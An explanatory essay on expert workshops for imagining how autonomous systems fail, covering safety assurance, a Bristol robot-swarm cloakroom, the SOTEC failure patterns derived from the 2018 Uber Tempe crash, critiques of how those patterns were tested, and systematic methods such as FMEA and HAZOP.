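# Expert workshops for imagining how autonomous systems could fail

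## What a risk-scenario workshop is and where it fits in safety assurance

A risk-scenario workshop is a meeting, or a short series of meetings, in which people who know a technical system or the place where it will work try to think of ways it could cause harm and write them down. Developers hold these workshops before a system goes into use. The workshops produce risk scenarios, which are short, step-by-step accounts of how a hazard could lead to harm in a particular setting. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a battery that can catch fire or a machine that can stop in a doorway. Autonomous systems, which pursue a goal without a person directing each action, are a hard case for these workshops, and driverless cars, inspection drones and robot swarms have made the work more pressing.

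The workshops serve a larger activity, safety assurance. Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, define assurance as providing "justified confidence" that a system has the properties it needs. For safety, that comes to four pieces of work. Developers identify the hazards. They judge the risk of each, which in the definition that Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, take from an international guide combines the probability of harm with its severity. They reduce the risk, by changing the design, limiting the use or adding a safeguard. Finally they argue the result in an assurance case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. (Engineers often call it a safety case.)

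### A cloakroom run by twenty robots

A group at the University of Bristol has built 20 small robots, each about ten inches square, to collect, store and return people's belongings in a public cloakroom. *Applying the “SOTEC” framework of sociotechnical risk analysis* (Winter, Downer and colleagues, 2024) describes the intended process. A guest puts a coat into an empty container. A robot drives underneath, raises a lifting platform and carries the container to a storage area. Later, a robot finds the guest by their phone's Bluetooth signal and brings the container back. The robots work as a swarm, in which each one reacts to its neighbours and surroundings and none has an overview. The engineers wrote some of the rules by hand and produced others by simulated evolution.

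The robots are real, but the cloakroom and the event company that would run the swarm are so far hypothetical. Engineers test the robots in a 4-by-4-metre laboratory space and in a simulation of it. The imagined events have 50 to 1,000 guests in Winter and colleagues' account and up to 10,000 in *AERoS* (2023) by Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, which sets out a safety assurance process for swarms.

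The requirements for the swarm include the following four. Each robot must carry less than 2 kg. Fewer than 10% of the robots may stand still for more than ten seconds outside the delivery site at any one time. The swarm must work on floors that slope between 0 and 20 degrees. A trained human must monitor between 5 and 20 robots at a time.

The rule about standing still came from the hazard of robots piling up and blocking a critical path such as a fire exit. With 20 robots, "fewer than 10%" means one robot at most. A companion rule makes every robot outside the delivery site move at least once every 100 seconds. So one robot can sit in front of a fire door for a minute and a half without breaking either rule. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), a later paper on the same cloakroom, adds a rule about place: no robot may enter a red zone at the fire exit, and no more than one may enter the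 amber zone around it. Whatever prompted the addition, someone who pictures an alarm, a crowd and one robot at the door will write a different requirement from someone who pictures "blockage" in general. This is the main reason to work with scenarios rather than bare lists of hazards.

### What happens to a hazard nobody thought of

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) divides the assurance of an autonomous system into eight phases. Developers define the operating context, then identify hazardous scenarios. Next they decide how the system will stay safe, write safety requirements, design the system, deal with component failures, plan for situations outside the intended context, and verify the result. Nearly all the work after the second phase draws on the list of scenarios. If a hazard is missing from the list, nobody estimates its risk, writes a requirement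 against it or designs a test for it. The assurance case can still have evidence for every claim it makes. Touzet and colleagues similarly argue that safety cases for advanced AI cannot replace scenario building, because the people who write them do not set out to map every route to harm.

The cloakroom provides a small example of this. *AERoS* requires the swarm to perform properly in a dry environment, and a matching requirement on test data has the engineers run all simulations in a dry environment. But guests come in from the rain, and Winter and colleagues report that the engineers were unsure what to do about dripping belongings. Simulations of a dry environment could not have revealed this problem. Whoever wrote "dry" had obviously thought of water on the floor, but it was harder to foresee that guests would carry it in.

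Some safeguards reduce harm even when nobody foresaw its cause. The Bristol robots must weigh less than 3 kg and slow to under a quarter of a metre per second within 3 metres of a guest, which makes even unforeseen collisions less severe. McDermid and colleagues also have developers revisit the phases as the design changes. But a general safeguard doesn't cover every kind of harm (a light, slow robot can still block a doorway), and revisiting the phases helps only if somebody brings a new idea.

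### Why autonomy makes the list harder to write

McDermid and colleagues mention an older driverless system, the Docklands Light Railway in London, where barriers keep people off the track and a signalling system governs every movement, so the engineers controlled the surroundings as well as the train. Newer systems work in places that are complex, changing and only partly visible to their sensors, toward goals that nobody has fully specified. A human driver told to go from York to London fills in the missing details. A developer has to decide in advance how the machine will fill them in, or train it on examples and hope it learns to fill them in correctly. McDermid and colleagues conclude that for many such systems the only realistic way to look for hazards is scenario by scenario, and that it is a constant worry whether there are enough scenarios.

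Machine learning adds to the difficulty because developers do not write the learned behaviour down, so they cannot read through it for hazards. Swarms raise a similar problem, even when no learning is involved, because their behaviour emerges from many small interactions. An engineer can inspect one robot's program line by line without finding the traffic jam that twenty robots will cause. Existing standards for industrial and service robots cover individual robots but not swarms, as Abeywickrama and colleagues point out in *AERoS*. Their diagram traces a fault in one robot through its neighbours to a swarm-level hazard, but they concede that the real sequence is much harder to separate into events and causes.

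A human supervisor is often the last safeguard, and the Bristol requirement of 5 to 20 robots per operator would allow one person to watch the entire swarm. Winter and colleagues cite research arguing that a single human cannot monitor or control a large group of robots. Whether the requirement is a safeguard or a hazard depends on factors outside the robots, such as how long the shift is, what the screen shows, and whether the event company has paid for a second operator. Failures of this sort are sociotechnical, meaning they arise from the interaction of technology with people, organisations and rules.

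Car makers have a vocabulary for what they have not thought of. ISO 21448, the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, concerns vehicles that cause danger although nothing in them has broken. The trouble may lie in incomplete requirements or in the technical limits of the system, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) summarises it; a camera that low sun blinds would be a case of the latter. Engineers who follow the standard sort driving scenarios by whether they know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. (In *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), which describes an earlier version, the words are "safe" and "unsafe".) Carried over to the cloakroom, the division looks like this:

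| | Hazardous (unsafe) | Not hazardous (safe) |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A robot stops in front of the fire exit | A robot carries a scarf across a dry, level floor |
| Unknown | No example possible: whoever writes one down moves it up a row | No example possible, for the same reason |

Engineers handle the two hazardous cells differently. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024), they evaluate known hazardous scenarios one by one and change the vehicle's functions until the risk is acceptable. For unknown hazardous scenarios, they have to show, by testing on a statistical basis, that the remaining risk is low enough. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) reports that the standard offers 16 methods for evaluating this remaining risk. Engineers must also set up monitoring before release, because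 hazards may still appear on the road.

A workshop is an inexpensive way to identify scenarios that were previously unknown. *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems* (2022), guidance from the French transport ministry's DGITM, gives this as the main purpose of generating scenarios, ahead of judging how serious they are.

Three cautions apply to the table. First, as Reichenbächer and colleagues stress, the number of scenarios in a cell does not measure the risk in it. A workshop can move fifty trivial scenarios into the known row and leave a fatal one in the unknown row. Second, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers foreseeable misuse and remote operators but leaves out component faults, cyberattacks and deliberate abuse, which a swarm's developers would also want to consider. Third, "unknown" always means unknown to particular people.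 A cloakroom attendant with twenty years' experience may know what happens when four hundred people want their coats at once, while the engineers have never seen it.

### The parts of a workshop

The methods differ, but their parts are similar. The facilitator, who runs the session and decides how to ask the questions, starts with a scope, which states the system, what it is doing, where, and among whom. McDermid and colleagues observe that the same humanoid robot presents different hazards in a factory and in a retirement home. For the swarm, the scope depends on whether the event has 50 guests or 10,000, and whether the workshop considers only the robots or also the company that runs them. A narrow scope can exclude a whole class of scenarios from the start.

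The next step is to choose the participants, who include the system's engineers, safety specialists, operators and people who will be physically near it. The facilitator gives them prompts. A prompt can be a guide word, which is a fixed cue such as "too late" or "not provided", or a failure pattern, which is a recurring way that sociotechnical systems have failed, described generally enough to apply to a new system. It can also be a half-finished scenario for the group to critique. DGITM describes a more mechanical method, in which experts combine driving environments, manoeuvres and the events that come before a collision. Ten of each make a thousand combinations, so a grid covers many cases but is tiring to work through.

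The participants then generate scenarios and discuss them. In an invented example for the cloakroom, guests hand in wet coats on a rainy day, a container drips along the robots' route, and a guest slips. Somebody who has worked at such events adds that the wettest half hour is also the busiest, because everyone arrives together, so the staff have no time to mop. An engineer replies that the containers could hold the water, and somebody else asks who would empty them. The discussion adds steps to the scenario, and about half of the steps in the final version concern people.

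Experts then judge each scenario's plausibility or probability. A plausible scenario is one they think could happen given what people know, while a probability puts a number on it. Winter and colleagues would have experts also weigh the strength of the knowledge behind a plausibility judgment. Touzet and colleagues want both scenarios and estimates, arguing that estimates alone give no full picture of the risk and that scenarios alone cannot support decisions about trade-offs. DGITM has a sensible rule that every scenario from the generation stage goes into the later quantified analysis, even if the analysts then mark it "implausible". Otherwise, a hazard casually dismissed in the workshop can disappear without a record.

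Expert elicitation is a set procedure for drawing judgments from experts, and it differs from a good conversation in being planned and recorded. The record should include the scenarios, judgments and prompts, along with the assumptions the group took as true without testing. After a September 2024 workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, Abeywickrama, Wheeler and their co-authors asked that an assurance case be explicit about its assumptions, both about what the system can do and about its environment. The breakout groups at that workshop, on rail, nuclear, underwater and drone robots, discussed what evidence an assurance case needs and were not meant to generate scenarios.

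Last, somebody turns the scenarios into requirements, because a scenario that never becomes a requirement changes nothing. The wet coats might lead to a requirement on the containers, on the floor covering, or on how many staff the event company must provide at the door. In *AERoS*, a safety engineering expert reviewed the requirements and the team checked nearly all of them in simulation.

An early workshop can still change the design, but its participants know less than they will later. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) quotes the technology scholar David Collingridge's observation that nobody can foresee the need to change a technology while it is easy to change, and that change has become expensive by the time the need is clear. The usual compromise is to hold a workshop early and revisit it later,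 which at least fits the loop that McDermid and colleagues draw around their eight phases.

### Safety imagination

A workshop's procedure only helps people who can imagine something they have not seen. Well before safety researchers took up the idea, C. Wright Mills used the title of *The Sociological Imagination* (1959) for a related ability, connecting a person's private troubles with the workings of a society. He distinguished one man's unemployment, which is a private trouble, from mass unemployment, which is a public issue. Ron Westrum, a sociologist of organisations, later wrote of "requisite imagination", the ability to anticipate what might go wrong with a design or a plan.

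Nick Pidgeon and Mike O'Leary described something close to a risk-scenario workshop in a 2000 paper on why technology and organisations fail. They built on Barry Turner's argument that disasters incubate for years while an organisation's shared beliefs hide the warning signs. Their guidelines for "safety imagination" are mostly advice for a meeting. Participants should fear the worst, play "what if" with potential hazards, suspend their assumptions about how people did the job in the past, and imagine near misses growing into accidents. The meeting should draw out differing viewpoints and leave no worst case unmentioned.

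Sociotechnical imagination, the term that Winter and colleagues use, is the same ability applied to a mixed system: foreseeing failures that arise between the technology and the people, organisations and rules around it. (It is a skill, and has little to do with "sociotechnical imaginaries", a scholarly term for a society's shared visions of the future it wants.)

Some evidence suggests that technically able people do not imagine possible failures unprompted. Boyarskaya and colleagues, who borrow the phrase "failures of imagination" from Arthur C. Clarke, read 35 preprints accepted at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that in 2020 required authors to state the possible harms of their work. Many authors treated harm as something that happens to companies or in mass disasters, or attributed bad intentions only to users. One group was sure that a failure of its method would have no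 negative ethical or social consequences. The sample is small, and the authors were writing for a conference deadline rather than taking part in a workshop, so the findings hint at habits but do not measure ability. Boyarskaya and colleagues offer the link to imagination as a conjecture.

They also observe that checklists tend to be general, that the norms behind them stay hidden, and that a list of harms can teach people to look only for what is on it. Winter and colleagues describe a checklist for robot swarms by Edmund Hunt and Sabine Hauert, with ten questions covering ethics, accountability, physical hazards and hacking. Such a checklist is worth keeping, but any prompt directs attention toward some failures and away from others. Much of the disagreement about workshops is over which failures to focus on, given the risk of missing others.

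### Four views on how to run one

Some researchers prompt experts with failure patterns from past accidents, as Winter and colleagues did with the Bristol engineers. Many systems engineers prefer to draw a model of the system, including its commands and feedback, and search it step by step using guide words. Specialists in expert judgment ask for probabilities. They test each expert on questions whose answers they already know and give more weight to well-calibrated experts, whose stated confidence matches how often they are right. Advocates of participation argue that the list of scenarios will be incomplete until operators, members of the public and other people outside the design team help write it. The four approaches differ on where ideas should come from, who counts as an expert, whether a scenario needs a probability, and how to tell whether the list is long enough.

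## Prompting experts with failure patterns from past accidents

Engineers mostly learn about failure through the things they build. They are more likely to know what a dead motor or a noisy sensor does to a robot than what happens to a test programme when the company halves its supervision, or when the people who notice a fault have no authority to stop work. Some researchers think experts can see such organisational and cultural failures in their own project if someone first shows them how an earlier system failed.

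One argument for prompting experts with patterns from past accidents is that organisational failures repeat. A robot cloakroom and a driverless car share few components, but both have a supervisor who gets bored, a manager with a deadline, and a gap between the people who run the system and those who write its software. Sociologists have described such conditions for decades. Charles Perrow argued that accidents may be inevitable in systems whose parts interact unpredictably and depend tightly on one another. Diane Vaughan described how a group can slowly come to treat departures from its own standards as normal.

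Accident investigations also contain facts that design documents don't. After a death, officials look at video, shift records and training material, and former employees talk to journalists. Without this material, experts tend to write down the failures they already think about at work. They can more easily consider whether a failure that happened elsewhere could happen in their own system.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply the argument to AI in general (AUC is a common measure of classifier performance). They say AI developers have not learned the lessons of earlier disasters, and they want engineers to treat social and organisational dynamics as a primary concern. They also find little help in current guidance. The risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency, describes risk management as a job for the whole organisation but deliberately does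 not prescribe how to do it, and the standards for individual processes concentrate on components. On this view, past accidents can supply the content that the guidance leaves out. This is a good reason to try the method, but it does not yet show that experts in a workshop find more failures with it.

### The crash in Tempe

The failure patterns that the Bristol researchers used come from a single accident. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road away from any marked crossing. One employee sat in the car to monitor it. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) reconstructs the accident from the investigation.

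The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Over the next four seconds, the software switched its label for her between a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". Each time the label changed, the software lost access to her earlier movements, which it needed to predict where she was going. It also did not account for the possibility that a pedestrian outside a crossing might be crossing the road. With 1.5 seconds left, she was in the car's lane, and the software treated her as a stationary object and adjusted the car's course slightly.

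The software classified Herzberg as a bicycle and detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had added a rule, called action suppression, that delayed any emergency manoeuvre by one second in case the alarm was false. At 39 mph, the car covered about 17 metres during the delay. The delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact, and an alarm sounded for the operator. The software still did not brake hard, because its designers had disabled emergency braking for cases where a collision was already imminent and relied on the operator to step in. They had also switched off Volvo's built-in braking system. That system would probably have prevented the death. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Police calculated that Herzberg had needed to walk another 2.1 feet to get clear of the car.

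The accident involved failures by Uber as well as by the operator, whose phone was streaming a television programme and who had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip. Five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had no routine system for checking whether operators were paying attention, no safety management system and no dedicated safety manager. Staff could not halt testing if they thought the cars were unsafe.

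Uber's operators regularly met people crossing the road away from crossings, as the pedestrian did, and their training taught them to look out for it. A workshop of Uber's software engineers might well have listed the same hazard. But the company lacked a reliable way to use operators' experience to change the software. People who favour accident patterns say technical prompts leave out this sort of failure.

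### From 48 reports to 24 patterns

Macrae collected 48 public documents about the crash. Eighteen came from the federal investigation, seven from Uber, and 23 from journalists, some of whom had obtained internal emails. He analysed them using a method that social scientists call constant comparison. He labelled everything in each document that seemed relevant to the crash, then compared the labels and merged them into fewer, more general concepts. He alternated between these steps until the concepts covered all the failures that the documents described. Finally, he checked the concepts against existing theories of accidents and grouped them under five sources of risk: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (to do with knowledge) and cultural. The initials form the framework's name, SOTEC.

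Under the five sources are 24 failure patterns. The table gives one for each source.

| Source of risk | Where the risk arises | One failure pattern | In the Uber crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | In the way technical and social parts of the system interact and depend on each other | Disruption amplifier: a feature that makes a small disruption grow into a situation that is harder to recover from | The software waited a second after recognising an emergency |
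| Organisational | In social processes, the organising of work, and human and contextual factors | Supervisory degradation: poor or shrinking arrangements for supporting and checking the people who supervise the automation | Uber went from two operators per car to one and did not routinely monitor their attention |
| Technological | In what the equipment can do, cannot do and makes easy to do | Hazard masking: a technical feature that accidentally hides a hazard or makes it ambiguous | A new label for Herzberg cut the software off from the record of her movement |
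| Epistemic | In the way people build up knowledge, and ignorance, about the system | Insensitivity to experience: a failure to notice or explore what events during testing mean for safety | Operators often met pedestrians crossing mid-block, but the software's handling of them stayed underdeveloped |
| Cultural | In shared values, beliefs, norms and practices | Concern quashing: staff lack the power or the encouragement to raise safety concerns | Staff had no authority to ground the cars |

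The patterns overlap a good deal. The one-second delay is an example of a disruption amplifier, but it also appears under three other patterns, including sensitivity smoothing, where designers damp a system's reactions to make it behave more smoothly. The loss of the second operator also appears under three patterns. Macrae says the patterns reinforce and overlap with one another, and he treats this as part of the explanation. For instance, he thinks pressure to drive more miles led to the cut in operators. Because of this overlap, a workshop that uses all 24 patterns as prompts will not get 24 separate ideas from them.

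A more serious limit is that Macrae studied only one company, and one that had a fatal accident. Some of the same conditions may have existed at companies whose cars killed nobody, in which case they would explain less about what causes crashes. The reports offer a little contrast, since other developers apparently let their staff halt testing, but there is no systematic comparison. Macrae calls the framework provisional. He offers examples from elsewhere to suggest that the patterns apply more widely. One, which he classes as hazard masking, is a medical model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk because hospitals had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, where they had done well. The example fits, but he chose it for that reason, so it is weak evidence that the patterns are general.

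### What the Bristol researchers did

Macrae gave no instructions for applying the framework, so Winter and colleagues devised a three-stage procedure. They were dissatisfied with existing analyses of robot swarms, which mostly trace an accident through a chain of events to a fault in one robot or its neighbours.

In the first stage, Peter Winter, the sociologist who led the study, observed three researchers over Microsoft Teams as they developed the AERoS process. One was a computer scientist who specialised in writing requirements for AI systems, and the other two were swarm engineers. Winter then introduced them to the five sources of risk one at a time, describing each aloud, giving Macrae's definition, and illustrating it with the Uber crash. Afterwards, he mapped all five onto the swarm himself.

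In the second stage, Winter wrote at least one scenario for each failure pattern, drawing on what he had observed and on published research. He presented each scenario to the three experts, asked what they thought of it and whether it was plausible, and adjusted it in response. He did not ask for probabilities. Winter and colleagues regard the scenarios as stories about what could happen and think numerical estimates are poorly suited to the organisational side of such a system.

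In the third stage they wrote a regulatory requirement for each pattern. Most of these are what they call "soft" requirements, which state a goal and leave open how to achieve it. A requirement typically calls for the opposite of the pattern. For example, if the pattern is that an organisation lacks people with safety expertise, the requirement is that the operator must have a safety team with clear responsibilities.

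The SOTEC scenarios look very different from the engineers' earlier work. AERoS sorts its requirements into performance, adaptability, environment and human safety. Winter and colleagues attribute a similar range of worries to the engineers, such as how much space the robots needed in the storage area, whether belongings might fall into the machinery, whether an operator could spot a battery fire quickly on the control screen, and whether a robot that stops two metres away is close enough for a guest with a visual impairment. All of these questions, including those about people, concern what happens in the room. The SOTEC scenarios include an event company that rushes the swarm into service under market pressure, one that avoids scrutiny by auditing itself, and staff who keep quiet about safety problems for fear of missing their targets.

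### Two patterns, from definition to requirement

One disruption amplifier in the Uber case was the rule that made the car wait a second in case the alarm was false. In the cloakroom scenario, one robot's upward-facing camera fails. The robot behaves as if it were carrying a container and takes precedence over other robots, so it clutters the floor. Winter and colleagues give a second version in which a broken motor strands a robot on an important path. The other robots may give way to it, which makes the jam grow.

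The two systems are very different, but in both, a rule that normally works well (wait for confirmation, give way to a robot with a load) makes a small fault worse. An engineer who understands the Uber example can check what each of the swarm's rules would do if the robot's information were wrong. This is probably the study's best illustration of how a failure pattern can help experts.

The requirement that follows says that the system must identify anomalies in individual robots and prevent them from causing wider disruption. As a possible strategy, a robot with a working camera could tell the faulty one that it is carrying nothing, and the faulty robot could then move somewhere safe and send out a warning. The requirement sets no threshold to test against. The older rule, that fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary outside the delivery site at any one time, is narrower, but an engineer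 can check it, and a large jam would break it. The suggested strategy also gives the robots one more way to affect each other, which Perrow's theory warns about, and it could fail if the robot doing the correcting has the broken camera. Winter and colleagues do not apply the failure patterns again to their remedy.

The supervisory degradation pattern leads to a better requirement. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars and only occasionally reviewed the footage from inside them. In the cloakroom scenario, the company running the swarm has no process for keeping its operators alert, and a lone operator misses a fault warning after nine hours on duty. The resulting requirement is to have rules and procedures that monitor and promote vigilance, such as limits on shift length or a second operator. This is still imprecise, but a regulator could quickly add a number to it.

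The engineers' original requirements have one trained person monitoring between 5 and 20 robots. Another of the new requirements, from a pattern called vigilance dependencies, is that safety must not depend on unrealistic monitoring by individual operators. The two requirements are in tension, and Winter and colleagues do not settle which should change. A team that wanted to use the results would have to resolve this first.

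The nine-hour scenario is close to its source, since Uber's operators worked alone in shifts of about eight hours. Several other cloakroom scenarios also stay close to the facts of the crash. As at Uber, near misses go unreviewed for days and the event company limits access to its database of safety incidents. The event company also fires its experienced operators, much as Uber disbanded a team of specialist test drivers. All of this could happen in a cloakroom, but a person who ran one might think first of the end of a concert, when every guest wants a coat and the operator has been called away from the screen to settle an argument about a lost scarf. (That scenario is invented, and nothing like it is in the tables.) Prompting experts with a failure pattern may lead them to adapt an old accident when they could be looking for a new one.

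### What "22 of 24" measures

Winter and colleagues report that the research team, working with the engineers and the computer scientist, recognised 22 of the 24 patterns in the swarm and reworded the other two. This result does not amount to a success rate of 92%.

Winter drafted the scenarios and the engineers reacted to them, so the figure measures recognition. It doesn't show how many of these failures the engineers would have found themselves, with or without the patterns. Broad patterns are also easy to recognise. One scenario begins by stating that a fault in one agent can cause other agents to fail, which is probably true of almost any swarm. A better test would include some patterns that shouldn't apply, to see whether the engineers reject them.

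The participants were also close to the study. The article identifies them by the initials DA, JW and SL, which match those of three of its authors, Dhaminda Abeywickrama, James Wilson and Suet Lee. If they are the same people, three co-authors judged the plausibility of scenarios that a fourth had written for their joint paper. Collaboration of this kind is normal in ethnographic research, but it makes polite agreement more likely. The study also had no comparison group of similar engineers who spent the same amount of time working from a blank page, a checklist or a set of guide words. Winter and colleagues do not say how far the engineers' comments changed the drafts.

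The three experts in the study knew about software and swarms, but many of the organisational and cultural scenarios are about the management of an event company, which none of them was there to represent. Their opinion that such a company might discourage complaints is reasonable but not expert. The same doubt applies to most workshops of this kind.

Macrae's framework has 24 failure patterns, with four structural patterns and five each under the organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural sources. Winter and colleagues say that they present 24 scenarios and 24 requirements, but their printed tables cover only 23 patterns, with sensitivity smoothing missing from the technological group. Its content seems to have moved to the neighbouring pattern of capability constraints, where the scenario is about an algorithm that smooths the robots' motion and delays their emergency stops.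 This is probably an editing slip and hardly affects the argument, but it leaves unclear whether the engineers considered sensitivity smoothing separately.

The two patterns that the engineers rejected are more informative than the 22 they accepted. One was simulatory inattention, Macrae's name for making too little use of simulation. At Uber, simulation was reportedly a neglected part of a programme built around driving on public roads. The Bristol engineers had the opposite problem, since they were doing much of their testing in a simulator. They renamed the pattern "insufficient testing", and the scenario became one in which engineers trust a simulated sensor range that real-world noise would shorten. Winter and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves 30 cm out of the way in simulation but only 10 cm in reality. The table still prints Macrae's definition, about too little simulation,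 beside this scenario about relying on it too much. Facilitators should welcome disagreements like this one, because comparing their work with Uber's helped the engineers identify a failure that applied to their own project.

The other was competitive secrecy, the reluctance to share safety data for fear of helping rivals or revealing weaknesses. The engineers preferred the name "technical novelty" because the swarm was at an early stage of development, yet the definition and scenario under the new name are still about withholding safety data. Elsewhere in the article, Winter and colleagues give what amounts to a university example of competitive secrecy, in which swarm engineers know of a faulty algorithm but don't tell another group because they are competing with it and hope to publish. The engineers may have found the pattern easier to see in a car company than in their own profession,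 although the article reports too little of the discussion to be sure.

Winter and colleagues acknowledge some of this, calling the study illustrative and the framework a relatively blunt instrument. They say the engineers' experiences, assumptions and professional commitments brought biases to the work, and they note that all the engineers were able-bodied, with no evident disabilities. The tables support this, since none of the printed scenarios involves a disabled guest, although the engineers had asked about guests with visual impairments. Macrae mentions that small delivery robots have trapped wheelchair users in the path of traffic, which is about as close to the cloakroom as a past accident could be, but he built his patterns from the Uber crash, so this incident did not become one.

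One requirement shows how such an assumption can go unchallenged. The robots may fail to recognise people who do not carry a phone with Bluetooth, which raises the risk of a collision. The requirement limits the system to what testing has shown it can do, for example by keeping people without a smartphone out of the area. That might prevent the collision, but it would also exclude many older guests, and anyone whose phone battery had died, from the cloakroom service.

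The study supports the modest claim that engineers whose own requirements had dealt with robots and floors were willing to accept that shift lengths, complaints and commercial pressure belonged in the safety analysis of their system. They also helped refine scenarios about these factors. This is useful because a team that considers such factors somebody else's problem will not write requirements for them. The study was not designed to test whether the patterns help engineers find failures they would otherwise have missed.

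### Later uses

Macrae has since applied the framework to healthcare. For *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (2024), he interviewed 35 people who develop, use, manage or regulate medical AI in England, five of them twice. About half were regulators or national standard-setters. He then sorted their answers using SOTEC as a template, adding a new category where something did not fit.

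The most prominent gap in the original 24 patterns, which were drawn from one car crash, was bias. Among the main worries of interviewees who worked with medical AI was that systems trained on past records would carry old inequalities into future care. This gap is the clearest warning for anyone who uses the original list as a set of prompts. Macrae added "embedded biases" to the structural patterns. Among the cultural patterns, he replaced existential pressure, the fear that the organisation will not survive unless it gets to market first, with "functionality hype". His interviews gave no sign that existential pressure was a prominent issue in healthcare, but only seven of the 35 interviewees worked for technology companies, so the people most likely to feel it were a small part of the sample. He also widened two other patterns that had been too closely tied to vehicles.

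The interviews also make the case for prompting less clear. Macrae's interview guide consists of open questions, such as how the technology might go wrong and harm patients, and contains no failure patterns. Interviewees still came up with organisational failures. Some described a hospital that rebuilds its procedures around an AI system that reads scans while the patient is still in the room, and is then stuck when the company behind the system shuts down. The interviewees did have some help, because Macrae had picked people with practical experience of deploying or overseeing these systems, and several of his questions were about governance. He also sorted the answers himself, using his own framework as the template, so it is unsurprising that nearly all the patterns survived. Even so, workplace experience may partly replace the accident patterns that helped the Bristol engineers, who had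 no real cloakroom to draw on.

Macrae's most recent version, in *Systemic AI Safety* (2026), sets out twelve questions for healthcare organisations under four headings: detecting harm, sharing data, investigating causes, and assigning responsibility for improvement. One is how an organisation will support staff and patients to recognise and report concerns, and who will review the reports. Users are supposed to consider each question from the structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural sides, so the five sources remain. But he no longer uses the failure patterns as prompts, and the questions are mainly about noticing and learning from failures once a system is in use.

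*Sociotechnical Challenge Modeling*, by Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, is the closest thing to a trial of the general idea, although it did not use SOTEC. The researchers made 11 cards, each describing a known difficulty with machine learning in health and social care, such as a tool whose objective does not match that of the staff who use it. They based the cards on their earlier fieldwork and theory, not on accident reports. Each card has a definition on the front, and an example and questions on the back. They tried the cards with 26 practitioners at two English organisations already deploying such tools, an adult social services department and a group of general practices, and then interviewed 11 of the practitioners.

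Participants said the cards raised difficulties they had not considered, and technical staff especially said they had started thinking beyond the technology. One participant contrasted the session with workshops that begin with "almost like a blank piece of paper". Ten of the 11 interviewees had used the examples, which they rated the most useful part. They said that examples from several different services had led them to perspectives they might have overlooked. At Bristol, by contrast, Winter illustrated all five sources with the same crash. The evidence for the cards is what participants felt they had gained, though they were at least considering a real system. The card study again had no comparison group, the lead researcher ran the sessions and knew the organisations well, and the general practices had time for only three of the cards.

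The same participants were much less happy with the second half of the workshop, where they chose remedies from a ready-made list. Some liked having half the thinking done for them, but most of those at the social services department said the list held back new ideas, and a director there said it had "stifled" creative thinking. Reinmund and colleagues redesigned the exercise so that participants first sketch eight ideas of their own in eight minutes, then turn the sheet over to see the list. They have shown the new version to two participants, who expected it to be useful, but have not yet tested it in a workshop. A facilitator could do the same with failure patterns by having the engineers write down their own scenarios before seeing the patterns. Comparing the scenarios written before and after would show what the patterns added, which the Bristol study did not measure.

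## Searching a model of the system step by step

Many engineers distrust a meeting whose results depend on who happened to speak up. People remember the failures they met most recently, the most confident participant tends to pick the topic, and a tired group can take its own silence as a sign that the list is complete. These engineers prefer to write down the parts of the system first, then ask the same questions about each one. Dull parts get as much attention as interesting ones, and anyone who reads the record later can see which questions the team skipped. Accident patterns also give a workshop a fixed list to work through, but that list comes from accidents elsewhere, while this one comes from the design being examined.

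*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) makes this criticism of the companies that build the most capable AI models. Their safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways of finding hazards, but Mylius found no systematic method in them. Such a workshop may well have found every important hazard, but he objects that nobody can check, so an assurance case that relies on its list cannot justify much confidence.

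### Components, flows and what-ifs

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is the simplest of the systematic methods. A team lists the components of a system and writes down how each one can fail, how the failure would affect the parts around it and the whole system, and how anybody would notice. In a common version, the team scores each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores to decide what to fix first. For a cloakroom robot, the list would start with the wheel motors, the lifting platform, the battery and the cameras. A burnt-out motor strands the robot, which matters little in the storage area but a great deal in front of a fire exit. Because FMEA starts from component failures, it doesn't cover cases where every part works but the robot stands in the wrong place.

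HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, comes from the chemical industry, where trouble often begins when a flow, temperature or pressure departs from what the designers intended. The team divides the plant into sections, states the intention for each (for example, cooling water flows from the tank to the reactor), and applies a list of guide words to it. These are usually "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "as well as", "part of" and "other than", with "early", "late", "before" and "after" for anything that happens in sequence. In the cooling example, "no" means that the reactor gets no water, and "reverse" means that its contents flow back into the tank. For each deviation that makes sense, the team records possible causes, consequences and existing safeguards, and assigns someone to follow it up. Engineers also apply the guide words to functions, such as "return the coat to its owner".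 A deviation can occur while every component is working, so HAZOP can find problems that FMEA cannot.

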